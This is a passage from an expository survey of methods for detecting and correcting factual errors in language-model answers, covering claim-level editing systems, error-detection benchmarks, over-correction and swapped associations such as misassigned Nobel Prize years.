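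They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 under three arrangements with similar budgets. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could use workers. In the third, the lead agent had to use workers and couldn't read the documents itself. The table shows the percentage of planted conflicts at each stage, averaged over the three models.

| Stage | One agent | Workers optional | Workers required |
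|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Both figures reached the lead | 50.2 | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| Both figures appeared in the report | 18.3 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |

When workers were required, they read more of the conflicting figures than a single agent did, but they passed on both figures for only 35 percent of the pairs they had found. A worker that sees only one of the two revenue figures may leave it out of its summary because nothing marks it as important. The lead agent then receives only the other figure and can't compare the two.

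The results depended heavily on how the documents were divided among the workers. When one worker had read both figures, the system flagged 34 percent of the conflicts, while a single agent flagged 23 percent of the same conflicts. When different workers had read the two figures, the system flagged 10 percent and the single agent 19 percent. Even when both figures reached the lead, it flagged 72 percent of the conflicts if one worker had supplied both figures and 17 percent if the figures came from separate reports, though the last percentage is based on only 35 cases.

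All three models performed best when using workers was optional, but not always because of what the workers contributed. The two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers reported both figures for less than 1 percent of the conflicts. Claude Haiku used workers every time, and its detection rate rose from 16 to 30 percent.

The third arrangement required workers, divided the documents between them and kept the lead from reading the sources, so the study can't separate the effects of these changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting workers' documents overlap and letting the lead check the sources. A system that merges finished answers could similarly keep the documents behind each answer, so that the merging model can look up a figure that one answer gives and another omits.

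## Checking and correcting an answer claim by claim

Editing a finished draft puts fewer correct statements at risk than merging several answers into a new text. Most editing systems follow some version of these steps:

1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Make each claim understandable by itself, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. Search for evidence, either once for the whole draft or separately for each claim.
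4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
5. Revise the contradicted claims and leave the supported ones alone.
6. Check the revised text again.

A single verdict on a whole answer can hide differences between its claims. In an example from *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks about the rules for a free trial, and the paper's system splits a model's one-sentence answer into five claims. The company's policy contradicts two of them, that the offer is open to all users and that nobody has to verify their identity. It supports two others, that the trial lasts 14 days and that verified new users can extend it once by seven days. It doesn't mention the fifth, that the trial includes priority email support.

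Splitting an answer into claims can cause errors. "Verified new users can extend the trial" becomes false if the splitter drops "verified", so Yu and colleagues instruct it to keep every negation, quantity, date and condition. They also hide the policy from the splitter so that it extracts the claims as the answer states them, without correcting them to match the policy.

Revising can go wrong even when every verdict is right. In the Nobel draft, an editor could fix claim (a) by changing Agostini to Aspect, and claim (b) by changing 2023 to 2022. Both edits would produce the same true claim, and the draft would no longer mention Agostini. Rechecking each claim separately would find no errors, so the editor needs to see the whole draft when making changes.

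### Claims that no evidence addresses

When the references neither support nor contradict a claim, an editor can keep it, hedge it or delete it. The best choice depends on how reliable the draft is and how much the references cover. If 80 of a draft's 100 claims are true, and the references support 60 percent of the true claims and contradict half of the false ones, then 32 true claims and 10 false ones are left unaddressed. An unaddressed claim then has a 76 percent chance of being true and is usually worth keeping. If only 40 of the 100 claims are true and the references cover the same shares, 16 true claims and 30 false ones are left, so the chance falls to 35 percent and deleting is safer.

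When a reference omits a fact, the omission matters more if the reference should have mentioned it. The Nobel announcement lists every laureate, so it effectively contradicts a claim that a fourth person shared the prize. Nobody would expect the announcement to name Austria's capital, so that omission is no evidence about whether the capital is Vienna.

Systems differ in how they treat claims that the references don't address. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) keeps them because deleting them gave worse results in early tests. Yu and colleagues count them as errors, which suits their example of a company that shouldn't promise email support its policy doesn't mention. Hedging is a reasonable compromise when a claim is useful but a mistake would be serious. The editor keeps the claim and adds a note that it found no confirmation.

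### Editing systems from 2022 to 2025

RARR, released in 2022, is the baseline for most later work. It writes questions about the draft, searches the web for each one and revises the draft after each result. Li and Flanigan point out that the many searches make it slow, and that a mistaken early revision can lead to more mistakes later.

In a 2023 experiment, researchers tested what information helped ChatGPT correct biographies it had written. They scored the words it added by how well they matched the words human editors added. ChatGPT scored 6.8 out of 100 without help, 10.0 with human labels marking each claim true or false, 16.8 with passages from Wikipedia, and 28.3 with both the labels and the passages.

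The passages and the labels helped in different ways. On a separate score for finding wrong words, ChatGPT got 45.3 without help and 43.9 with the passages, so they didn't help it find its mistakes. When the labels were added, that score rose to 63.5, and the share of cases in which ChatGPT left the text unchanged or called it error-free fell from 37.3 to 3.9 percent. The correction scores are low partly because a good correction in different words earns little credit. But a real system wouldn't have human labels, so it would probably do worse.

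*RE-EX* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that turns the draft into short questions and searches for the answers. The model then explains each error before revising the draft. In one example, the draft lists 94 operating nuclear reactors in the United States, but a search result gives 93. The model states the discrepancy and then changes the number.

On 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 that people had already checked fact by fact, Re-Ex corrected 52.2 percent of the false facts with GPT-3.5 as the editor, compared with 36.9 percent for RARR. With GPT-4 as the editor, the figures were 50.2 and 39.1 percent. With GPT-3.5, Re-Ex was also faster, taking 12.5 seconds per biography compared with 107 for RARR. However, deleting a false fact could count as correcting it.

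**Searching once.** RAC retrieves documents once for the original question, checks all the claims against them and revises the draft once. The table shows its results on biographies, measured with FActScore, which estimates the percentage of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Model | Closed-book draft | Closed-book draft, corrected | RAG draft | RAG draft, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
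| GPT-3.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |

RAC greatly improved the closed-book drafts, but every model did even better when it had the references while writing. Correcting these reference-based (RAG) drafts added only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Some of the smaller models' improvement also came from using a stronger model as the editor. For Llama 3's corrected scores, GPT-3.5 did the checking and correcting. When Llama 3 corrected its own closed-book drafts, it scored 76.7.

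RAC took 3.9 times as long as writing a RAG answer without correction, while RARR took 70 times as long. EVER, a slower system, checks each sentence with several searches and up to two rounds of correction. Li and Flanigan tested a faster version of EVER that corrects the sentences after the whole answer is written. This version raised the score of GPT-3.5's closed-book drafts to 93.3, compared with 88.2 for RAC, but took 98 times as long as writing a RAG answer. Repeated checking can therefore be worthwhile when speed doesn't matter.

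*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which focuses on the second and third steps. RARR's questions can miss the point of a claim. For example, when a draft called Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes, a system of this type asked how tall the mountain was. FIDES searches for the claims themselves, after replacing "it" with "Mount Rainier" so that each search query names its subject.

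Yan and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well the retrieved evidence supported each answer. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, FIDES scored 71.4 and RARR scored 53.4. FIDES's score fell to 66.9 without the instruction to replace pronouns and to 60.2 when the system searched with questions instead of claims. The paper reports average gains of 13 to 19 points across the datasets, depending on the model.

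Nearly all of this gain came from finding better evidence. FIDES's edits typically changed its recall and precision by only a point or two, and sometimes lowered them. The test also measured how well web pages supported the text, not whether the text was true, so an edit that copied a page's mistake would have raised the score.

### How well models find planted errors

All of these systems need a model that can recognize an error. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HaluCheck, a benchmark that tests this ability separately from writing. The researchers had three language models plant errors in encyclopedia passages and question-and-answer texts in English and Chinese. The errors assigned a fact to the wrong person or place, changed a number or date, or added an invented detail.

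Some of the planted errors were obvious, such as changing an Israeli music duo's nationality to Norwegian and its founding year from 2010 to 1985. Others were subtle, such as changing a song's publication year from 1941 to 1942 and its record number from 20-1637 to 20-1638, and citing a magazine article that doesn't exist. The researchers kept a text only if all three models rated it highly, and people who inspected a sample found about 98 percent of the planted errors valid.

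Fourteen models then read 1,000 texts in each language, some altered and some not. They could answer that a text contained errors, that it didn't, or that they were uncertain. "Uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50 percent. If a model reported errors, it also had to mark the exact words that were wrong and correct them.

The table shows English results for eight of the models. The "right when certain" column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out uncertain answers. The locating score is an F1 score, and the last column covers only the errors a model had already located.

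| Model | Detection score | Uncertain (%) | Right when certain (%) | Locating score | Located errors corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 16.6 | 92 | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 0.9 | 82 | 60.1 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 8.5 | 74 | 47.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 75 | 42.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3 | 55.6 | 84 | 42.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5 | 15.6 | 66 | 25.3 | 40.5 |
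| Qwen3 235B | 61.8 | 27.1 | 66 | 28.3 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8 | 0.3 | 54 | 25.4 | 15.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84 percent in Chinese too, while most models scored between 50 and 70 percent in each language. GPT-5 Mini's detection score was low mostly because it was uncertain about more than half the texts. When it did give a definite answer, it was right more often than GPT-5.4.

Correcting the errors was much harder than noticing that a text had some. On average across both languages, the models located 41.5 percent of the planted errors and corrected 47.1 percent of those, so they fixed only about a fifth of the total. Only about 35 percent of the passages they marked contained a planted error. A few of the others may have contained real mistakes from the source texts, but an editor that revised every marked passage would mostly be changing text that was already right.

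In the main test, the models could use only their own knowledge. Qiu and colleagues also gave web search results to five Qwen3 models, which helped them detect, locate and correct errors and left them uncertain less often. Search generally helped more than extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The stronger models benefited least. Weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it, because the results were sometimes incomplete or off topic and the weaker models used them poorly.

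Extended thinking also helped models locate and correct errors. In one case, a text said that Samsung's televisions ran webOS. With thinking, the model recalled that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen. In another, thinking stopped a model from reporting an error in a correct description of a film.

Thinking also made the models more likely to give a definite answer about things they couldn't know. HaluCheck includes 500 English articles about things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 93.2 percent of them uncertain and the rest false, while GPT-5 Mini labeled 93.4 percent false and the rest uncertain. GPT-5 Mini gets the higher score, but Gemini's caution is more useful in an editor, because an obscure subject that a model hasn't encountered may well be real.

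Models trained on planted errors partly learned to recognize signs that an error had been planted. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 5,000 examples for each task, and the models' scores on HaluCheck rose. On outside test sets, they did better in Chinese but worse in English. HaluCheck still seems to be a fair guide to natural errors, at least for ranking models, since models' accuracy on planted and natural errors in English had a correlation of 0.95.

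Even with references, systems are better at detecting that an answer contains unsupported claims than at locating them. Yu and colleagues tested their system on 2,675 answers for which it had the source documents. It scored an F1 of 84.5 for deciding whether an answer contained unsupported claims, but only 47.5 for marking the exact words. Human annotators also miss unsupported content. When Yu and colleagues relabeled these answers, they found 1.68 times as many cases as the original annotators had.

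### When the evidence doesn't fit the claim

A checker often fails because the search didn't find the relevant evidence. In the 2023 work on biographies, researchers examined 30 claims that ChatGPT had misjudged when given Wikipedia passages. For 70 percent of them, no passage contained direct evidence. In another 17 percent, other passages distracted ChatGPT from the right one, and it simply misread the right passage in only 3 percent. Some claims are difficult for any search. For example, confirming that an actor did not appear in a film can require reading the whole page.

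The evidence for a claim can also be scattered across a reference. In the free-trial example, three separate sentences establish who can have the seven-day extension, and no two neighboring sentences are enough. Yu and colleagues' system first reads the policy in short overlapping pieces, which makes contradictions easier to spot. It finds support for the extension only in the next step, when it checks each claim against the whole policy.

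Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied what happens when a system splits a claim into parts but doesn't match the evidence to each part. They used 399 complex rumors from Twitter, which split into 1,169 smaller claims. For each smaller claim, people picked out the relevant sentences from news articles and judged it true, false or unverified. Qwen3-14B then classified each whole rumor as true or false.

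When Qwen read the rumor unsplit with all its evidence, its F1 score was 56.4. The table shows its scores with split claims.

| Verdicts on the small claims | Evidence matched to each small claim | All evidence repeated for each small claim |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 62.7 | 58.7 |
| None | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 59.6 | 43.4 |

Splitting clearly helped only when Qwen had both matched evidence and human verdicts. With repeated evidence and its own predicted verdicts, Qwen did much worse than without splitting. The last row comes from a smaller set of rumors, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the other rows, but the gap between its two columns is large. On another fact-checking dataset, which had no matched evidence or verdicts, splitting the claims lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8.

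The type of mistake a checker makes also matters. Akhter and colleagues tried a second checker, a smaller network that labeled 35 percent of the small claims unverified, compared with 16 percent for Qwen. It was worse at judging them, with an F1 of 45.8 against 56.9. Yet with matched evidence, its verdicts led to almost the same final score as Qwen's, 58.4 against 59.6. The researchers conclude that abstaining does less damage than giving a wrong verdict. That is plausible, but the smaller network's result varied by 12 points between runs, and its caution meant it caught only 4 percent of the false claims, compared with 31 percent for Qwen.

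### Changing what was already right

*Over-correction* means changing a true claim because the checker mistook it for an error. It is a serious risk when most of a draft is right. In Akhter and colleagues' test, only 28 percent of the small claims that Qwen labeled false were false according to the human annotators. An editor that acted on those labels would have made more harmful changes than useful ones.

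Suppose an editor spots 80 percent of false claims and repairs 80 percent of those, but also flags 10 percent of true claims and spoils half of those. In a draft of 100 claims, 50 of them false, it repairs 32 and spoils 2 or 3. If only 5 of the 100 claims are false, it repairs about 3 and spoils almost 5, so the draft ends up with more errors than it started with.

In Li and Flanigan's tests, Llama 2 raised the score of its closed-book biographies from 48.7 to 79.8 by correcting every claim without first judging which were false. The same procedure lowered the score of its RAG biographies from 90.2 to 81.4. When Llama 2 corrected only the claims it judged false, the RAG biographies scored 90.7, but the closed-book biographies scored only 50.4, apparently because it approved most of its own errors.

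Re-Ex's results allow a rough estimate of how many true facts an editor loses. When GPT-3.5 revised the biographies with no evidence and no explanation step, it corrected 8.4 percent of the false facts, and 62.2 percent of all facts were right afterward. So at most about 41 percent of the facts were false at the start. With the full method, GPT-3.5 corrected 52.2 percent of the false facts, but only 71.5 percent of all facts were right afterward, so at least 15 percent of the true facts must have disappeared or changed. By the same calculation, RARR lost at least 17 percent, and Re-Ex with GPT-4 lost at least 8 percent. An automatic checker counted the facts, so some of these losses may be rewordings it failed to recognize.

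Rewriting an answer can also introduce new errors. RARR lowered the score of GPT-3.5's RAG biographies from 93.4 to 85.5. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, RARR lowered one accuracy measure from 67.2 to 63.3 and EVER lowered it to 55.7, while RAC raised it to 70.4. In a manual comparison, Li and Flanigan found that RARR consistently lost information and introduced more false claims than RAC, though RAC occasionally introduced some too.

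FIDES had a similar problem. Yan and colleagues report rates of "abnormal editing" from 20 percent with Llama 3 as the editor to 43.75 percent with GPT-3.5. These rates seem to be the share of test setups in which editing lowered a score, not the share of individual edits that were wrong.

Li and Flanigan also tried leaving a draft alone unless the checker found at least one false claim. This simple protection prevents needless rewriting of good answers, but if the checker reports even one error, the whole text can still be changed.

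### Checking without references

A model can also check a draft from memory, which uses fewer resources than consulting references and works when no good reference exists. Kim and colleagues compared this with web search by removing parts of Re-Ex. In the "own answers" rows below, the model answered the checking questions from memory. The two columns for each editor show the percentage of false facts it corrected and the percentage of all facts that were right afterward.

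| Evidence | Explains errors first | GPT-3.5: false facts corrected | GPT-3.5: all facts right | GPT-4: false facts corrected | GPT-4: all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 8.4 | 62.2 | 24.5 | 67.7 |
| None | Yes | 28.7 | 65.4 | 26.7 | 70.9 |
| Own answers | No | 40.3 | 67.7 | 31.8 | 66.7 |
| Own answers | Yes | 39.9 | 68.8 | 35.5 | 67.5 |
| Web search | No | 25.4 | 67.5 | 45.2 | 74.7 |
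| Web search | Yes | 52.2 | 71.5 | 50.2 | 74.9 |

Just asking GPT-3.5 to revise its text achieved little, but asking it specific questions about the text brought out knowledge it had failed to use. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they don't recall when answering directly. When GPT-3.5 didn't explain the errors first, its own answers worked better than web results.

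GPT-4 gained less from checking itself. It corrected 35.5 percent of false facts when it answered questions from memory and explained the errors, compared with 24.5 percent when it revised directly. But the share of all facts that were right stayed almost the same, at 67.5 percent, so it must have lost about as many true facts as it gained. Web search raised the share of right facts to 74.9 percent.

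Self-checking is also likely to be least effective on the least accurate drafts. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between how accurately models wrote about subjects from Chinese Wikipedia and how well they located planted errors in Chinese texts. A model that hasn't learned when Alain Aspect won his prize may write the wrong year, and is then unlikely to detect the mistake when it checks the draft.

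## Swapped associations

The Nobel draft gives Alain Aspect the year that belongs to Pierre Agostini. This kind of error is harder to find than an ordinary wrong date because every name and year in it is familiar. It is also harder to fix, since correcting the text for only one of the two men leaves it wrong or incomplete.

### A true value on the wrong item

An answer contains a *swapped association* when it gives an item a value that is wrong for that item but correct for another item in the same set. In the example, the items are the six laureates and the values are their prize years.

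These errors often come in pairs, as in the draft, which swaps the two men's years. They can also occur alone. If a draft dated both men's prizes to 2023, only Aspect's year would be wrong, but it would still be the year of Agostini's prize.

Several other errors look similar but need different checks:

| Error | Example | Source of the false part |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped association | Alain Aspect shared the 2023 prize. | Another laureate in the set |
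| Invented value | Alain Aspect shared the 1950 prize. | Nothing in the set |
| Same-name blend | Dick Hanley, the Olympic swimmer, died in 1970. | A football coach also named Dick Hanley |
| False order | Amy went out with John, and then Mike turned violent. (The violence came first.) | The order of true events |

In a same-name blend, two people who share a name appear to be one person. In a false order, the events all happened but are put in the wrong sequence, so each statement may still be true on its own. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) identifies another closely related error, the reversed relation, which keeps the right items but swaps their roles, as when a text says that a student taught her teacher.

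In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted swaps separately from other errors, using pictures instead of text. Seven models answered 9,580 questions about groups of three to six similar objects, such as the color of the leftmost car in a row. A wrong answer counted as a swap if it was the color or position of another object in the group. Swaps made up 5.8 percent of all answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, 9.3 percent from Qwen3-VL-Plus and 34.0 percent from the much older LLaVA-1.5. In six of the seven models, swaps were more common than wrong answers from outside the group.

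In about 81 percent of the swaps, the model took the value from an object right next to the correct one. Because most groups had only three objects, choosing at random among the wrong objects would pick a neighbor about 60 percent of the time. The models therefore picked neighbors only about 21 percentage points more often than chance.

### Why checks miss them

Swapping the two names in claims (a) and (b) corrects the draft without adding or removing any words. Both versions therefore get the same score on any measure that only counts the words a draft shares with its references.

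Checking for names that aren't in the source doesn't catch swaps either. *SEVA* (2026) describes a checking system that correctly rejected a claim that Marie Curie discovered penicillin, because the source named Alexander Fleming. The paper suggests making such systems stricter about names that don't match the source. This would catch a name from outside the source, but not a swap, which uses only names that appear in it.

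Splitting an answer into claims can also hide the error if the pieces are too small. Suppose a checker splits claim (a) into "Agostini won a Nobel Prize in Physics" and "a Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded in 2022". Both pieces are true, but neither contains the false link between Agostini and 2022. Claim (b) splits the same way, so the checker approves all four pieces and misses both errors.

Even if claim (a) is not split, the checker must match each name to the right year. If it reads both announcements as one long text, it will find Agostini, 2022 and a physics prize, and can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the draft.

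### Swaps from memory

The Nobel draft is a closed-book answer, so its error arose in recall. False pairings in the training data are one possible cause. *DATE-LM* (2025) chose 20 correct answers and replaced each with the same wrong name in half of its training examples. A small model, Pythia 1B, learned some of the false pairings and gave them about a third as often as the true ones.

A model could also confuse two laureates without being trained on a false statement about them. Texts describe physics laureates from neighboring years similarly, so a model that has learned the dates only weakly may struggle to distinguish them. This is a plausible explanation for the Nobel draft, but these experiments don't test it.

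### How a model keeps pairs together while reading

When the facts are in the prompt, the model has to track which value goes with which item, which researchers call *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using short texts about two people and two countries. One text said that Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lived.

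They found that the model marks each pair with a shared tag, which they call a *binding ID*. Like everything else in the model's internal state, the tag is a list of numbers, and the model adds it to its representation of the word:

- state at the person's name = information about the person + person tag k
- state at the country's name = information about the country + country tag k

Here k is the number of the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

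To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 texts. They could then swap the tags inside the model without changing the prompt. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B gave the answer the text supported.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person (%) | Question about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
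| Between the countries | 0 | 3 |
| Between the people | 0 | 1 |
| Between both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping the tags on one side made the model swap the two answers. Swapping them on both sides matched the pairs again and restored the correct answers. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depended on the tags rather than general disruption.

Tags can also be closer together or farther apart. When the researchers gave two pairs nearly identical tags, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing between two answers. Similar tags could therefore cause swaps, though the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

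Binding IDs appeared in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model tested, but at least one question-answering task involved a different mechanism. Binding IDs also apply only to facts in the prompt, which Feng and Steinhardt distinguish from facts stored in the model's parameters. They therefore don't explain how the closed-book Nobel draft went wrong, but they matter when a model checks that draft against the two announcements.

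*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts containing up to 20 groups of items. It found that locating an answer by its position, for example by identifying Bob's pair as the second and then retrieving the second city, works well at the start and end of a long list but becomes imprecise in the middle. There, position alone explained only about 20 percent of one model's behavior. Earlier work had suggested that models find answers mainly by position.

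The models compensate for this with two other methods. They can look for the group that contains the word in the question, or follow a direct pointer to the answer. A mathematical model that combined all three methods predicted the language models' next-word probabilities with 95 percent agreement.

When the researchers altered the position signal, answers that none of the three methods predicted tended to come from positions close to the one the signal indicated. If the same imprecision causes natural errors, a model reading a long table of laureates would be most likely to confuse neighboring rows in the middle. The pictures in InstaBind-Lite gave a similar result, but with different models and a different kind of input.

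Binding is also harder when a sentence makes a model attach information about two people to the same word. According to *Slot Machines* (2026), Qwen3-32B barely beat chance on such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were almost perfect on some simpler sentences used for comparison. A model could score up to 75 percent on the harder sentences by tracking only one of the two people and guessing about the other, so a score in that range doesn't show that it can do the task.

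### When the right value is present but unused

A model can pick the wrong value even when its internal state contains the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, February 2026) showed this with small models and artificial texts. One text might set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with long stretches of filler after each, and the model would then have to give the value of KEY1. In a harder version, the text gave one key several values in turn, and the model had to give the first.

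The researchers separated errors in which the model gave none of the roughly 50 possible words from errors in which it chose the wrong one. Wrong choices were more common in most of the difficult tests, making up 65 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's errors on the two-key task with 256 tokens of filler and 98 percent of Llama 3.2 3B's errors with 2,048. Not all of these were swaps, because a wrong choice could be any other word on the list.

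For cases where Qwen had chosen the wrong word, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple program that predicts the right answer from the model's internal state. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe was right 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing. With 512 tokens, it was right 39 percent of the time, so the right answer had become harder to recover but hadn't disappeared.

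They then restated the correct pairings every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen's score on the two-key task rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct rose from 0 to 85 percent on the same task with 2,048 tokens. But on the harder task with 2,048 tokens, Llama rose only from 0 to 0.3 percent, because it had mostly stopped answering with any of the listed words.

This is good evidence that distance from the question caused many of the errors. But the restated text contained the correct answer, which a real system would first have to find. The researchers also designed comparisons with irrelevant and false reminders but don't report the results of those comparisons. In a more natural task about notes, with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, reminders brought Gemma close to a perfect score but only partly helped Llama.

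Researchers may also be unable to make a model use the right answer, even when they can read it from the model's internal state. *Legible Failures* (2026), a paper on detecting and repairing binding errors, cites another 2026 paper on this problem. According to that paper's title, such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations".

### Merging people with the same name

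A model can also pair facts wrongly when it merges several texts, because it has to rewrite sentences about different people as one account. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied this problem with people who share a name. They collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography.

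Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley, an Olympic swimmer born in 1936, died in California in 1970. The swimmer died in 2022, and the man who died in 1970 was a football coach with the same name. Wikipedia supports each statement for one of the two men, so the text scored 100 percent on FActScore, which checks each fact separately.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, *D-FActScore*, adds two steps:

1. Split the text into single facts.
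2. Group the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the one real person who best matches each group.
4. Check every fact in the group against that person's page only.

The score is the percentage of facts that are supported. All the facts about Hanley form one group, and the swimmer's page doesn't support the claim about the coach's death, so the biography scores only 67 percent.

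Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | Real people included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. ChatGPT usually kept people with the same name apart, while Llama usually presented them as one. The new score also reversed the order of the two open models. Llama copied sentences from the passages more closely, but Tulu was better at separating the people.

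The paper's abstract says D-FActScore was over 10 percent lower than FActScore for four open models, but its tables show gaps that large only for Llama 2 13B. When software scored biographies for all 500 names, the gaps for the other three ranged from about 2 to 8 points. The real gaps may be larger, because the software gave Llama 2 13B a D-FActScore of 86.4 on the biographies that people scored at 78.4.

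D-FActScore could help with the Nobel draft even if a checker had split the claims too finely. If a reader would connect "the prize was awarded in 2022" with Agostini, that claim belongs in his group and is checked against his page, which wouldn't support it. But Chiang and Lee didn't test swaps between people with different names, and the method requires references already sorted by person.

### True events in a false order

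In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built the *MontageLie* benchmark from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story in which they happened in the new order.

The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that changed order. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighboring events gives 0.1, which falls in the hardest of the four difficulty levels. The table shows how often each method scored a true summary above a false one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time.

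| Method | Average | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| ROUGE-1, which counts shared words | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3 32B reading the whole text | 63.5 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole text | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 57.9 |

FActScore did no better than guessing because the individual events were all true. Zheng and colleagues' own method, *DoveScore*, separates events from descriptions and also checks the order of the events it has verified:

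score = α × (share of events that are true) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are true)

α is the share of all facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the amount of shuffling. DoveScore beat FActScore by 14.8 points, but it beat GPT-4o mini reading the whole text by only one point and did slightly worse at the hardest level. Most of its gain over FActScore could therefore come simply from considering the events together. The models were fairly small or old, so newer ones may do better.

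### Naming the type of error

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, planted several kinds of error in texts based on news and encyclopedia articles. In some texts, they replaced a name with another from the same source, which usually produces a swapped association. In others, they merged two related sentences and gave one subject the actions or attributes from both. A merged sentence about the Nobel prizes might say that Agostini won for both attosecond pulses and entangled photons.

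Models had to name the type of error in each of 519 texts or say that there was none. The table shows the percentage of texts they labeled correctly when the prompt included no examples.

| Model | Names and shortened phrases | Pronouns and merged sentences | Reversed cause or order | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 42 | 17 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 50 | 3 | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 38 | 27 | 54 |
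| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| InFi-Checker, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 95 | 87 | 89 |

These figures understate how many errors the models detected, because errors they detected but mislabeled counted as failures. The published percentages also imply that the name category contains only 21 texts.

Bai and colleagues trained InFi-Checker on errors made by the same procedure, which gave it a large advantage. On summaries with human-labeled errors, it scored about 77 percent, close to GPT-5's 76.5. Training on merged sentences clearly helps a model recognize similar ones, but it is less certain how much it helps with natural errors.

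### Repairing the Nobel draft

The editing systems described earlier mostly judge and revise claims separately, but a swap involves at least two items. A more suitable procedure is:

1. Establish which person or thing each name refers to.
2. Keep the item and its value together in every claim, such as "Agostini shared the 2022 prize".
3. Make a table of items and values, with a column for the draft and one for each reference.
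4. Mark every draft value that contradicts a trusted reference. If the wrong value belongs to another item, check that item too.
5. Correct all the marked values in one edit, then make the table again from the new text.

For the draft, the table looks like this, with the two announcements combined in one column:

| Laureate | Year in the draft | Year in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Alain Aspect | 2023 | 2022 |
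| John Clauser | not mentioned | 2022 |
| Anton Zeilinger | not mentioned | 2022 |
| Pierre Agostini | 2022 | 2023 |
| Ferenc Krausz | not mentioned | 2023 |
| Anne L'Huillier | not mentioned | 2023 |

Aspect has Agostini's year and Agostini has Aspect's, so the editor has to correct both. Other edits leave a problem:

| Edit | Result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the year in claim (a) | Both men shared the 2023 prize | Aspect's year is still wrong |
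| Change only the name in claim (a) | Aspect shared both prizes | One claim is false, and Agostini is missing |
| Change the name in (a) and the year in (b) | The draft says twice that Aspect shared the 2022 prize | Agostini is missing |
| Exchange the two names or the two years | Each man has the right year | None |

In a longer text, it matters whether the editor swaps the names or the years. If claim (a) also said that Agostini won for attosecond pulses, changing his name to Aspect would create a new error, while changing the year would make the whole sentence true. The editor should make the change that leaves the rest of the sentence correct.

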